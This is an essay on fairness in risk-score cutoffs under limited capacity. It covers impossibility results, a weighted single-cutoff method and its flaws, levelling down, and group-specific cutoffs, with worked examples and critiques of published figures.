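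false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

The formula follows from counting people. The ratio (1 − precision)/precision is the number of needless selections per high-risk person found. Multiplying it by recall gives needless selections per high-risk person, found or not. Multiplying again by b/(1 − b), the number of high-risk people per low-risk person, gives needless selections per low-risk person.

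If two groups have equal precision but different base rates, the ratio of false positive rate to recall must differ between them, so the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same recall. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. At equal precision, the ratio would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

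Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cutoff. They considered three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- High-risk people have the same average score, y, in both groups.
- Low-risk people have the same average score, x, in both groups.

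Calibration makes a group's scores add up to its number of high-risk people. Divided by the size of the group, this gives

(1 − b)x + by = b, or x = b/(1 − b) × (1 − y)

Two groups with different base rates can have the same average scores for low-risk people (x) and high-risk people (y) only if prediction is perfect, with x = 0 and y = 1. In the 1,000-person example, the average score of high-risk people is 0.45 in group A and 0.36 in group B, and that of low-risk people is 0.18 in group A and 0.15 in group B.

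Both theorems allow equal recall across groups, but some other measure must then differ. Equal base rates do not guarantee equal recall. The well-recorded and poorly recorded groups have equal base rates, but recall is 0.8 in the first and 0 in the second. When base rates are equal, an easy way to meet all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions is to give everybody the same score, which is useless for choosing people.

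The conflict can be mild in practice. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, show that if small differences between groups are acceptable, many models come close to meeting several of the criteria at once. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, put a size on the conflict. For a score that is calibrated across the population as a whole, they prove that

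miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (one group's share of high-risk people − its share of low-risk people)

Imbalance here is the weighted difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". They conclude that accuracy and fairness go together, because a more accurate score makes this budget smaller.

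That conclusion holds for the net total, but there can still be a recall gap. In the information-gap example, each of the two groups contains half of the high-risk people and half of the low-risk people, so the budget is zero. But high-risk people have an average score of 0.65 in the well-recorded group and 0.20 in the other. The total is zero only because low-risk people in the well-recorded group have lower scores than those in the other group, which offsets the gap among high-risk people. Elzayn and Goldin point out that this can happen and do not claim that such offsets are ethically acceptable.

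### Does unequal recall show unequal treatment?

Different error rates do not always show that an institution holds one group to a harsher standard, though people often read them that way. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain why in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. They examine the outcome test, which compares how often decisions succeed across groups. Under this test, if police searches of Black drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of White drivers, that suggests officers search Black drivers on weaker grounds.

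In their example, every White driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and every Black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches of White drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time, even though officers apply the same threshold to both groups. The threshold is visible only in borderline cases, those at the margin. The success rate averages over everyone beyond the margin, which is why the problem is called inframarginality.

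The same rates can result from opposite kinds of discrimination. Simoiu and colleagues construct a case in which officers search 71% of one group and 64% of another, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches, respectively. These rates could result from a lower search threshold for the first group or, if the risk distributions had different shapes, for the second. When the researchers estimated the thresholds directly from 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, they found that the outcome test could also mislead in practice.

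Corbett-Davies and colleagues extend the argument to algorithms, proving that for almost every set of continuous risk distributions, the best policy violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. Recall depends on the distributions in the same way. They argue that forcing the rates to match can harm people in every group. With accurate diabetes scores, a 1.5% risk cutoff would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. Screening 75% of each group would deny tests to some Asian Americans who need them and give tests to some White Americans who would be better off without them.

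That objection is weaker when places are scarce. The diabetes example assumes enough tests for everybody, but with a limited number, a place taken from one person goes to another, who may well benefit from it. Moving places away from the people with the highest scores still lowers the expected number of cases found, but it does not leave everyone worse off.

A common cutoff also does nothing for the high-risk people it leaves out. Kleinberg and colleagues say that people in different groups who turn out the same way should be treated comparably, which Elzayn and Goldin call horizontal equity. The 100 high-risk people in the poorly recorded group need help as much as the 100 in the other group, but they miss out because the institution knows less about them, which is partly its own doing. If a county deleted one group's records, that group might lose every place even though the scores could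 still be calibrated and the cutoff could still be the same for everyone. An auditor would need to compare recall across groups to see the problem, because checking only the cutoff and the calibration would not reveal it.

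## Can a single cutoff be tuned to balance safety, efficiency and equity?

An institution could assign weights to missed cases, needless interventions and the gap between groups, add up the weighted values at every possible cutoff, and use the cutoff with the smallest total. Singh and colleagues turn this into a method with a hard cap on the number of interventions. They allow only one cutoff for everybody because they hold that separate cutoffs by race or sex are unlawful in fields such as hiring and lending.

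### How the method chooses a cutoff

The total for a cutoff τ is the loss

loss(τ) = α × FNR(τ) + β × FPR(τ) + γ × Δ(τ)

where FNR is the miss rate, FPR is the false positive rate and Δ is the recall gap. The institution sets the weights: α for safety, β for efficiency and γ for equity. Choosing a cutoff then takes four steps.

1. Take a trained model and a validation set, which is a sample of people whose outcomes the institution knows and who were not in the training data.
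2. Compute the loss at each cutoff on a grid between 0 and 1. The cutoff with the lowest loss is τ_free, and this search ignores the budget.
3. Compute τ(C), the lowest cutoff that the budget allows, from the scores alone.
4. Use the larger of the two, τ* = max(τ(C), τ_free).

If τ_free would select too many people, step 4 replaces it with τ(C). Otherwise step 4 keeps τ_free, and some places may stay empty. This rule has the same form as the exact rule for an institution that weighs only misses against needless interventions, but uses τ_free instead of the cost-based cutoff t.

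In step 3, tied scores can push the number of people selected over budget. In the 1,000-person example, the formula gives τ(C) = 0.4, but 250 people score 0.4 or more, so the software has to raise the cutoff to the next score, 0.6.

The weights are also easy to misread. Setting α = β = 1 looks like treating the two errors as equally bad, but the weights apply to rates, and the rates have different denominators. In the example, each miss adds 1/216 to the loss and each needless intervention adds 1/784, so one miss counts as much as 3.6 needless interventions. In general the ratio is

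(α/β) × (1 − b)/b

At a base rate of 1%, equal weights make one miss count as much as 99 needless interventions. If the equity weight γ is zero and the scores are calibrated, the best cutoff under equal weights is the base rate. With α = 1 and γ = 2, one percentage point of recall gap counts as much as 4.3 missed cases in the example.

### How the cutoff responds to the weights

Singh and colleagues prove that raising α, the weight on the miss rate, never raises the cutoff τ*. The miss rate grows with the cutoff, so extra weight on it penalises high cutoffs most. Raising β never lowers τ*, for the opposite reason, and a larger budget never raises it.

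They can prove less about γ, because the recall gap can widen and then narrow as the cutoff rises. Their result covers only a range of cutoffs over which the gap keeps widening, where a larger γ never raises the best cutoff. In the example, the gap is widest at a cutoff of 0.6, so more weight on equity favours moving the cutoff away from 0.6, whichever side it is on. With α = β = 1 and no budget limit, the best cutoff is 0.4 when γ is 0 and drops to 0.2 once γ passes about 0.31.

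The theorem also gives a critical capacity C*, the share of people who score at least τ_free. With a budget of C* or more, the institution can use τ_free. With a smaller budget, the cutoff is τ(C), and small changes in the weights don't affect it. In the example with α = β = 1 and γ = 2, τ_free is 0.2 and C* is 0.56, so the institution would need 560 places to use τ_free.

### Where the rule goes wrong

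Singh and colleagues set out to find the cutoff with the lowest loss among those that fit the budget. The theorem describes how the max rule behaves but does not prove that the rule finds this cutoff. The table gives the loss at each cutoff in the example, with α = β = 1 and γ = 2.

| Cutoff | People selected | FNR | FPR | Δ | Loss | Fits 120 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | Yes |
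| 0.8 | 40 | 0.852 | 0.010 | 0.112 | 1.085 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 120 | 0.630 | 0.051 | 0.166 | 1.013 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 250 | 0.389 | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.820 | No |
| 0.2 | 560 | 0.102 | 0.467 | 0.046 | 0.660 | No |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | No |

The lowest loss, 0.660, is at a cutoff of 0.2, which selects far more people than the budget allows. The rule therefore chooses 0.6, where the loss is 1.013. Selecting nobody also fits the budget and has a lower loss, 1.000, so it is the true solution to the problem as stated.

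The max rule works if the loss never falls as the cutoff rises above τ_free. With calibrated scores, the combined loss from misses and needless interventions meets this condition. Adding the equity term breaks this condition, because the equity gap vanishes when nobody gets a place. Here, as the cutoff rises, the loss climbs from 0.660 to 1.085 and then drops to 1.000.

Multiplying the loss by 216 expresses it in missed cases. Filling the 120 places finds 80 high-risk people, which avoids 80 misses. It also causes 40 needless interventions, which count as 11 misses, and a gap of 16.6 percentage points, which counts as 72. These penalties total 83, more than the 80 misses avoided, so the loss is lower if the programme leaves every place empty.

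Few institutions would accept that trade, in which 80 people lose help they need and the only thing gained on equity is that both groups go without. Correcting the algorithm is easy, since it only has to search among the cutoffs that fit the budget. But the corrected version would advise this institution to close its programme, so the deeper fault is in the loss. Filling the places has a lower loss than leaving them all empty only if

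α × recall > β × FPR + γ × Δ

In the example with α = β = 1, this holds only when γ is below 1.92. Singh and colleagues tested the weights in the table, among others.

The uncorrected rule can select nobody too. With α = 0.5, β = 1 and γ = 2, selecting nobody has a loss of 0.5, while the next best option, a cutoff of 0.2, has a loss of 0.609. The rule therefore sets τ_free above every score and leaves all 120 places empty.

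### Narrowing the gap by leaving places empty

If an institution fills every place, that fixes the single cutoff, so the weights it gives to safety, efficiency and equity don't affect who is chosen. Without changing the scores, it can't move a place from group A to group B, because it would have to choose someone in B over someone in A with a higher score. It can narrow the gap between the groups only by raising the cutoff and leaving places empty.

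Raising the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.8 narrows the gap from 0.166 to 0.112, but only because the institution misses 30 more high-risk people in A, compared with 18 more in B.

Levelling down means narrowing a gap between groups by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) applies this term, which comes from philosophical debates about equality, to algorithms. Its example is a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for White patients. The hospital can move some borderline Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", which reduces accuracy somewhat but catches more cancers. If a gap remains when the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable, the hospital could still close it by moving White patients from "high risk" to "low risk", but this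 would leave more White patients with undetected cancers and help no Black patients.

According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, levelling down is common because parity requirements do not specify what level of recall or selection the groups should share. Developers usually choose the most accurate version that meets the requirement. Changing decisions on the least certain cases reduces accuracy least, so the usual solution raises the worse-served group's rate a little and lowers the better-served group's rate a little. Publishing each group's recall next to the gap, Δ, would reveal this, which a report of the gap alone hides.

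A budget complicates the idea of levelling down, because giving one group more places means giving another fewer. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, accept that some rebalancing is necessary when resources are limited, and suggest that deliberately leaving resources unused for the sake of equality could also be called levelling down. By that test, moving a place from A to B is not levelling down, because somebody in B gains, but raising a single cutoff above τ(C) to narrow the gap is, because it leaves places unused.

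Evidence of levelling down also comes from real data. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) compared several fairness methods on US census data, without an intervention budget. One method, which sets a cutoff for each group to equalise both recall and false positive rates, lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. On a measure that gives high-risk and low-risk people equal weight, the worst-off subgroup lost 3.2 points and the population lost 5.7. Tomar concludes that the method made the model worse for everyone rather than shifting the harm onto one subgroup.

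This also happened in a live system when Meta, under a legal settlement, changed how it delivers ads for opportunities to even out who sees them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change improved the settlement's own measures but made the ads more expensive, so people saw fewer of them. The settlement did not require Meta to maintain the total number of views.

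### What the experiments found

Singh and colleagues tested their method on the COMPAS data, the diabetes data and the US income data, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient boosting model. They used half of the data for training, 20% (the validation data) to choose the cutoff and 30% to test it. Because τ(C) comes from the validation data, the share selected in the test data can differ slightly from C.

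They varied the budget and tried 36 combinations of weights, with α at 1, 2 or 3, β at 0.5, 1 or 1.5, and γ at 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. A 25% budget determined the cutoff in 80.8% of 9,000 configurations.

| Budget C | Average recall | Average recall gap | Budget set the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.255 | 0.142 | 98.7% |
| 0.15 | 0.312 | 0.138 | 94.2% |
| 0.20 | 0.368 | 0.131 | 87.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.127 | 80.8% |
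| 0.30 | 0.525 | 0.119 | 68.4% |
| 0.40 | 0.682 | 0.108 | 42.1% |

Between budgets of 10% and 30%, each extra percentage point of capacity added about 1.35 points of recall. The gap narrowed as well.

Singh and colleagues conclude that capacity dominates ethical priorities, but that partly reflects the weights they chose. α is larger than β in seven of their nine combinations. With a calibrated score and no equity term, such weights put the best cutoff below the base rate, which usually means selecting many people. When they varied α alone, the budget determined the cutoff in 32.2% of cases at α = 0.5, 72.1% at α = 1, 98.4% at α = 2 and every case from α = 3 upwards. The budget would determine the cutoff less often for an institution that was more concerned about needless interventions.

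On COMPAS, raising γ from 0.5 to 3 reduced the average gap from 0.195 to 0.164, but it also reduced average recall from 0.325 to 0.262. Singh and colleagues' theorem implies that γ has no effect when the budget sets the cutoff, so the weights cannot then divide a limited budget among the three aims, although the paper presents them as the main way to do so. The averages must therefore have changed only because of configurations where the cutoff was above τ(C). With one cutoff and a fixed model, recall falls only if the cutoff rises, so the smaller gap came from selecting fewer people. Recall fell by 19% and the gap by 16%, so the gap grew from 60% to 63% of average recall.

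Whether that is levelling down depends on what happens to selected defendants. If they receive support, both groups get less of it. If they are detained, fewer people lose their liberty, and the people left worse off are those whom the released defendants go on to harm.

GetFair, another method that tunes one cutoff, has a similar weakness. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested it on Canadian student records in *Fairness Theatre* and list a substantial loss of accuracy at high fairness weights among the method's limitations.

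The COMPAS results suggest that the problem with the loss also occurs with real data. At a full budget, Singh and colleagues report a recall of 0.409 and a gap of 0.317. They do not give the false positive rate, but it would be about 0.10 if 48% of defendants reoffended, as in the version of the data that Goethals and colleagues used. With α = β = 1, leaving every place empty would then have a lower loss than filling them all whenever γ was above about 0.96. Three of the four values of γ that Singh and colleagues tested are above that.

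### How far to trust the figures

The figure of 9,000 cases overstates the evidence, because three datasets, three models and 36 weightings make only 324 distinct configurations. The 9,000 are probably resamples, since Singh and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of the test data for each pair of dataset and model. If each pair contributed 1,000 cases, the nine published rates give exactly the reported total of 7,275 cases in which the budget set the cutoff. Resampling the test data cannot change whether the budget binds, because both τ_free and τ(C) come from the validation data. The narrow confidence intervals also reflect only one random split of the data into training, validation and test sets.

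Singh and colleagues' comparison with other fairness methods is unfair to those methods. They report that at the same 25% budget, demographic parity, which requires selecting the same share of each group, had a recall of 0.181 on the income data, 0.075 on COMPAS and 0.006 on the diabetes data, and they describe this as a collapse. But the parity rule selected only 17.2%, 8.0% and 0.9% of people, leaving between about a third and nearly all of the budget unused. Its recall was close to that of a lottery selecting the same number of people, since a lottery's recall on average equals the share it selects. Their version of equalized odds, which requires equal recall and equal false positive rates across groups, used the whole budget but also performed like a lottery, with recall between 0.240 and 0.260.

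An institution can achieve parity and still use the scores, by taking the highest-scoring people within each group until the places run out. Goethals and colleagues compared this approach with an ordinary ranking that filled the same number of places. Averaged over budgets from 1% to 100%, demographic parity reduced recall by 0.024 on Adult, an older census dataset, and by 0.016 on COMPAS. Equal recall reduced it by 0.012 and 0.007. Neither rule came close to making performance collapse, but the averages include large budgets, under which the choice of rule matters less, and on both datasets precision fell most when few people could be selected.

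The framework's own headline results are also hard to reconcile. Singh and colleagues report a recall of 0.702 on the income data in one table, without saying which model or weights produced it. Another table gives average recalls of 0.613 for gradient boosting and 0.556 and 0.542 for the other two models. The averages could be lower because they include configurations that left places empty, but a model should have the same recall under any weights whenever the budget sets the cutoff. Gradient boosting could have had a recall of 0.702 in those cases only if its recall was near zero in the other 13%. The other two models' averages are too low for that explanation, even if they found nobody in that 13%.

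The COMPAS figures fail the same check. The budget set the cutoff in 83.4% of the gradient boosting cases. If recall were 0.409 in all of those cases, average recall would be at least 0.341, even if it were zero in the rest. The published average is 0.319. The other two models have the same problem.

With a budget of 25%, a recall of 0.702 on the income data is possible only if at most 35.6% of people (0.25/0.702) earn more than $50,000, and reaching it at that base rate would require perfect predictions. If 85% of the people selected were truly high earners, the base rate would have to be about 30%. Singh and colleagues cite *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) as the source of the data. In its nationwide 2018 version, always predicting the more common outcome is right 63.1% of the time, so 36.9% of people are high earners and recall can't exceed 0.678. Ding and colleagues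 also provide the data by state and year, and a state with lower incomes might fit. The 1994 Adult data, in which 23.9% of people are high earners, might also fit. We can't tell whether 0.702 is a good result or an error without knowing which sample Singh and colleagues used.

It is also unclear which diabetes data Singh and colleagues used. They cite a 1988 study that forecast the onset of diabetes from records of Pima women in the United States. SCI2S's *Pima Indians Diabetes data set* describes 768 women aged 21 to 81, with far too few over 80 to compare recall for them and younger patients. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Diabetes 130-US Hospitals for Years 1999-2008* (2014) is a better match. It has 101,766 hospital records, groups ages in ten-year bands up to 100, and is for predicting readmission within 30 days. Singh and colleagues describe their task as a stand-in for hospital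 readmission, so the citation is probably a mistake.

None of this affects the theorem, which is about the rule, not the data. The broad pattern is also credible, because a tight budget will override weights that would otherwise lead to selecting many people. But the specific recall figures are a poor guide to what a hospital or court should expect.

### Using the weights as a record of priorities

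Institutions often choose cutoffs without writing down why. Under the framework, they must state how they weigh misses, needless interventions and gaps between groups, so anyone can recompute the cutoff. The framework also gives C*, the budget below which those priorities stop affecting the result. The table applies the method to the example.

| α | β | γ | Needless interventions equal to one miss | Best cutoff without a budget | C* | Cutoff with 120 places |
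|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | Above 0.8 | 0 | Above 0.8 |

The weights in the first four rows all select the same 120 people, although one row gives equity a large weight and the other three give it none. The rows differ only in how many places the institution would want, which is 250 under the first row, 560 under the second or third, and no more than it already has under the fourth.

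Anyone considering the fifth row should know that its equity term is heavy enough to leave every place empty. This happens even though the row treats a miss as almost twice as bad as a needless intervention, which sounds like a cautious policy for a support programme. Readers can't see this from the three Greek letters, so the institution should also publish how many needless interventions the weights imply it would accept to avoid one miss, and how many missed cases it would accept to narrow the gap by one percentage point.

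## What do separate cutoffs for each group gain, and what do they cost?

An institution with one cutoff for everybody can narrow a recall gap only by leaving places empty. With a separate cutoff for each group, it can move places from one group to another and still fill them all. It will usually find fewer true cases, because a single cutoff on a calibrated score already finds as many as the scores allow. This loss, compared with the list that finds the most true cases at the same budget, is called the price of fairness.

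The best-known version of the idea is equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It requires recall to be the same in every group. An institution can meet this requirement without retraining its model by lowering the cutoff for the group with low recall and raising it for the other. The institution needs past records of scores, groups and outcomes to set the cutoffs, but only a person's score and group to apply them.

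### Moving 18 places

With a cutoff of 0.6 for everyone, group A in the 1,000-person example gets 80 places and group B gets 40. Suppose the institution moves 18 places from A to B. In group A it still takes all 30 people at 0.8, but it picks only 32 of the 50 people at 0.6, by lottery. In group B it takes all 40 people at 0.6 or above and picks 18 of the 60 people at 0.4 by lottery. On average it finds 43.2 high-risk people with A's 62 places and 33.2 with B's 58. Recall is about 0.354 in both groups.

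Each move takes a place from someone with a 60% risk and gives it to someone with a 40% risk, which lowers the expected number of cases found by 0.2. Eighteen moves reduce that number from 80 to 76.4 and precision from 0.667 to 0.637. Expected cases found fall by 10.8 in group A and rise by 7.2 in group B.

On the same problem, raising the single cutoff to 0.8 lost about 9 cases for each percentage point of gap it closed, compared with about 0.2 for separate cutoffs. Singh and colleagues reject group-specific rules on legal grounds but concede that such rules can reach better combinations of fairness and accuracy.

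At the final allocation, moving one more place from A to B would lose 0.6 of a case in A and gain 0.4 of a case in B. An institution that chose this allocation on its merits, rather than to satisfy a rule, would have to value finding one high-risk person in B as much as finding 1.5 in A.

Equal recall also changes who receives unnecessary interventions. The share of low-risk people selected falls from 6.9% to 5.0% in group A and rises from 3.4% to 6.1% in group B. This matters little if the intervention is a phone call offering help with the rent, but if it is an invasive test, the rule that helps B's high-risk members exposes more of B's low-risk members to harm.

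Real scores usually vary more smoothly than the example's five values, so the first person to lose a place in A and the first to gain one in B would have almost the same risk. Swapping them would lose almost no efficiency. As more places move, the gap between the two cutoffs widens, and the total loss grows roughly with the square of the number moved.

### Fitting equal recall to a budget

Equal recall does not settle the cutoffs by itself, since recall could be 0.2 in both groups or 0.9 in both. The budget picks out one level. Goethals and colleagues find it with a sweep:

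1. Choose a target level of harm. If the harm is the miss rate, a target of 0.6 means a recall of 0.4.
2. For each group, find the cutoff that puts the group's harm just under the target.
3. Count the people who score at or above their own group's cutoff.
4. If there are too many, accept more harm. If there are places left, accept less. Repeat until the total just fits.

| Target recall | Places for group A | Places for group B | Total |
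|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 51 | 46 | 97 |
| 0.40 | 71 | 69 | 140 |
| 0.35 | 61 | 57 | 118 |
| 0.354 | 62 | 58 | 120 |

Rodolfa and colleagues find the group cutoffs in one pass. For each person in past data, they calculate the recall that the person's group would reach if everyone in the group with at least that person's score were selected. They sort everybody by that recall, lowest first, and take the first k people, where k is the number of places. Both teams then carry forward each group's share of the places instead of the cutoffs, because new people's scores never match the old ones exactly and the old cutoffs could select too many people or too few.

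The sweep aims at equality, but an institution could arrive at the same list by trying only to make the worst-off group's harm as small as possible. Goethals and colleagues prove that under a budget this leads to equal harm across groups. The best solution uses every place, because any spare place could go to the worst-off group and reduce its harm. It also leaves no group better off than the rest, because that group could give up a few places to the worst-off group and reduce the largest harm further. This does not involve levelling down, because every place a group gives up goes to the worst-off group.

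The proof requires a harm that shrinks whenever a group gets more places, as the miss rate does, but it leaves the choice of harm open. That choice can change how places should be divided. If the harm is the share of a group's members who are high-risk and missed, the single cutoff of 0.6 already equalises it, at 68 of 500 people in each group, so no places should move between groups.

### Why equalized odds may need a lottery

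Hardt and colleagues' stricter requirement, equalized odds, is that every group have the same recall and the same false positive rate. They explain it with ROC curves, which plot a group's recall against its false positive rate at every possible cutoff. An institution satisfies equal opportunity by picking a point at the same height on each group's curve. If the curves are continuous, it can always do this with one fixed cutoff per group.

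Equalized odds requires every group to have the same true and false positive rates, but the groups' ROC curves may not meet anywhere useful. An institution can get around this by assigning people in a group at random to a stricter or a looser cutoff, which lets it reach any point on the straight line between two points on that group's curve. If it ignores the score for some people, it can also reach points below the curve. All groups can reach the same point only if it lies under every curve, so the group with the least informative scores limits what the institution can do for everyone.

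In the example, equalized odds with 120 places gives 64 to group A and 56 to group B. Group B's places go to its highest scorers, with a lottery among those scoring 0.4. The score works slightly better for group A in this range. A's 64 highest scorers would include 44.4 high-risk people, but the institution can find only 42.0 if it is to match B's true and false positive rates. It would have to give about six of A's places to people drawn at random from the rest of the group, which lowers recall in A without finding any more high-risk people in B.

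| Rule for the 120 places | Places for A and B | Recall in A and B | False positive rate in A and B | Found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff | 80 and 40 | 0.443 and 0.277 | 0.069 and 0.034 | 80.0 | 0.667 |
| Equal opportunity | 62 and 58 | 0.354 and 0.353 | 0.050 and 0.061 | 76.4 | 0.637 |
| Demographic parity | 60 and 60 | 0.344 and 0.362 | 0.048 and 0.064 | 76.0 | 0.633 |
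| Equalized odds | 64 and 56 | 0.345 and 0.345 | 0.058 and 0.058 | 74.4 | 0.620 |

The user guide for Fairlearn, a widely used open-source fairness toolkit, includes an example of how strange the randomising can get. The example predicts readmission from hospital records and equalises both rates across racial groups. The resulting rule ignores the score for 44.5% of Asian patients and flags each of them with a probability of 51.1%. An Asian patient with the lowest possible score would therefore have a 23% chance of being flagged, compared with about 4% for a white patient with the same score. The guide warns that this is levelling down and is unacceptable in some applications.

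Hardt and colleagues compared a lender's profit under several rules, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They modelled a lender that profits from any borrower with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single cutoff for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. The lender could make as many loans as it liked, so these figures combine the profit lost by choosing different people with the profit lost by making a different number of loans.

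They also argue that equal opportunity gives the lender a good incentive to invest in better predictions, because the lender loses money when its predictions are poor. Under a single cutoff, the badly predicted group bears the harm instead. I think a fixed budget weakens this argument. A programme with 120 places spends the same money under either rule, and the 10.8 cases that group A loses are people who needed help. That loss gives the institution a reason to improve its predictions only if somebody holds it to account for the number of cases it finds.

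### Software that accepts a budget

*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source toolkit of the same name that can choose cutoffs under a fixed budget. The user names one measure to optimise and one to constrain. To apply a budget, the user can constrain the share of people selected and maximise recall in the worst-served group, which amounts to equal recall when the whole budget is used. The software sorts each group by score, counts the high-risk and low-risk people above every possible cutoff, and tries the combinations. The number of combinations multiplies with each added group. In a laptop test, the search took 0.04 seconds with two groups and 43 seconds with five.

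OxonFair normally uses one cutoff per group with no lottery, though Delaney and colleagues describe an extension that randomises. With coarse scores, cutoffs without a lottery may not help. In the example, lowering B's cutoff to 0.4 adds 60 people, but raising A's to 0.8 frees only 50 places, so the best pair that fits the budget is still 0.6 for both groups.

Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer follows Hardt and colleagues' method. The user chooses a rate to equalise across groups and a measure to maximise, such as accuracy. The selection rate can be used for either, but the user cannot cap it, so the resulting cutoffs may select far more or far fewer people than the budget covers. Since version 0.13, the user can allow a small difference between groups, except under equalized odds.

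Trimming such a list afterwards does not work well. Rodolfa and colleagues tried it on Johnson County's list of 500 people. They trained a model with a method that limits differences in recall between groups, then took the 500 highest scores. The resulting list was no more equal than one from an ordinary model, and much less equal than one made with group-specific cutoffs. A method can equalise recall at its own default cutoff and still leave large gaps further up the ranking.

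More recent work makes a budget easier to include. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) gives a procedure that adjusts a trained model to satisfy any set of limits on averages. Its examples are fairness rules, a cap on how often a model may decline to decide, and a cap on how many decisions may differ from an older model's. The paper does not work through a cap on interventions, but such a cap has the same mathematical form as the cap on declining, and the procedure accepts several limits at once.

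In the solution, each limit has a weight, and each person gets the decision with the lowest loss once the weights are included. In the example, where the aim is to find the most cases, using a place adds 0.49 of a case to the loss. The equal-recall rule makes a case in group A count as 0.82 and a case in group B as 1.23. Selecting someone in A with a score of 0.6 is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.82 = 0.49, and selecting someone in B with a score of 0.4 is worth 0.4 × 1.23 = 0.49. Both values equal the weight on a place, so selecting and not selecting give the same loss, which is why the lotteries fall at those two scores.

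Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, work directly with the ROC curves and can satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision at the same time, each within a tolerance. They also keep the number of "interventions" small, but they use the word for predictions that the adjustment changes, not places on a programme. Their method sets no budget, but one would not be hard to add, because the share of people selected is a weighted sum of the groups' recalls and false positive rates, which the method already optimises.

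### What limits the price

Any two lists of the same length differ by a number of swaps. Goethals and colleagues use this to write the price as

cost = p × c

where p is the share of the population who lose a place to somebody else and c is the average cost of a swap. In the example, 18 people out of 1,000 lose a place, so p is 0.018. Measured in recall, a swap that loses 0.2 of a case has c = 0.2/0.216, or 0.93. The cost is 0.017, which is the 3.6 lost cases divided by 216.

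Even without data on the swaps, an institution can calculate an upper limit on the loss from separate cutoffs. When the loss is measured in recall, c cannot exceed 1/b, the value it would have if every swap replaced a certain case with a certain non-case. The loss in recall is therefore at most 0.018/0.216, or 0.083, which is five times the actual loss. Goethals and colleagues put the upper limit for the loss in overall accuracy at p, but it should be 2p because a single swap can turn two correct decisions into wrong ones.

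The share p can't exceed the budget, because only people who have a place can lose one. It also can't exceed the share left out, which is the tighter limit when nearly everyone gets a place. For most measures, the loss from separate cutoffs is also small if the smallest group is small, since there are few people to swap in.

With a tight budget, a fairness rule can therefore lower recall only slightly, but it can lower precision a lot. Suppose the institution in the example had only 10 places, and a fairness rule made it miss 5 cases it would otherwise have reached. Recall would fall by 0.023 and precision by 0.5. Both drops reflect the same five people, but the drop in precision is more informative for somebody running the programme, because five cases are half of the most that 10 places could reach.

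### Six datasets and four public programmes

Goethals and colleagues measured the loss of precision on six datasets, compared with an ordinary ranking. The table gives this loss averaged over all budgets.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups by | Difference in base rates | Loss under demographic parity | Loss under equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | High income | Sex | 19.5 points | 0.025 | 0.009 |
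| COMPAS | Not reoffending | Race | 24.6 points | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| Dutch census | A prestigious job | Sex | 29.9 points | 0.028 | 0.007 |
| Law school | Passing the bar exam | Race | 19.8 points | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| CelebA | Earrings in a photo | Sex | 29.8 points | 0.069 | 0.009 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin cancer in a photo | Skin colour | 4.0 points | 0.001 | 0.000 |

On average, equal opportunity reduced precision less than demographic parity did on all six datasets, usually because it needs fewer swaps. The loss was greatest at low selection rates on four of the datasets, at middling rates on the Dutch data and at high rates on the law school data. A large initial gap between groups did not always lead to a large loss. At one budget on the Adult data, for example, the ordinary ranking was very unequal, but a fair list was almost as precise.

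Goethals and colleagues altered the Adult data one feature at a time to see what affects the precision lost to a fairness constraint. The loss fell when they brought the groups' base rates closer together or made the disadvantaged group smaller. It also fell when they added random noise to everyone's data, because a poor model has less precision to lose. When they added noise to the disadvantaged group alone, the loss rose, and much faster for equal opportunity than for demographic parity, because equalising recall requires the institution to move many places to a group in which it can hardly tell who needs one. Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a version of equal opportunity for limited capacity that keeps the loss bounded.

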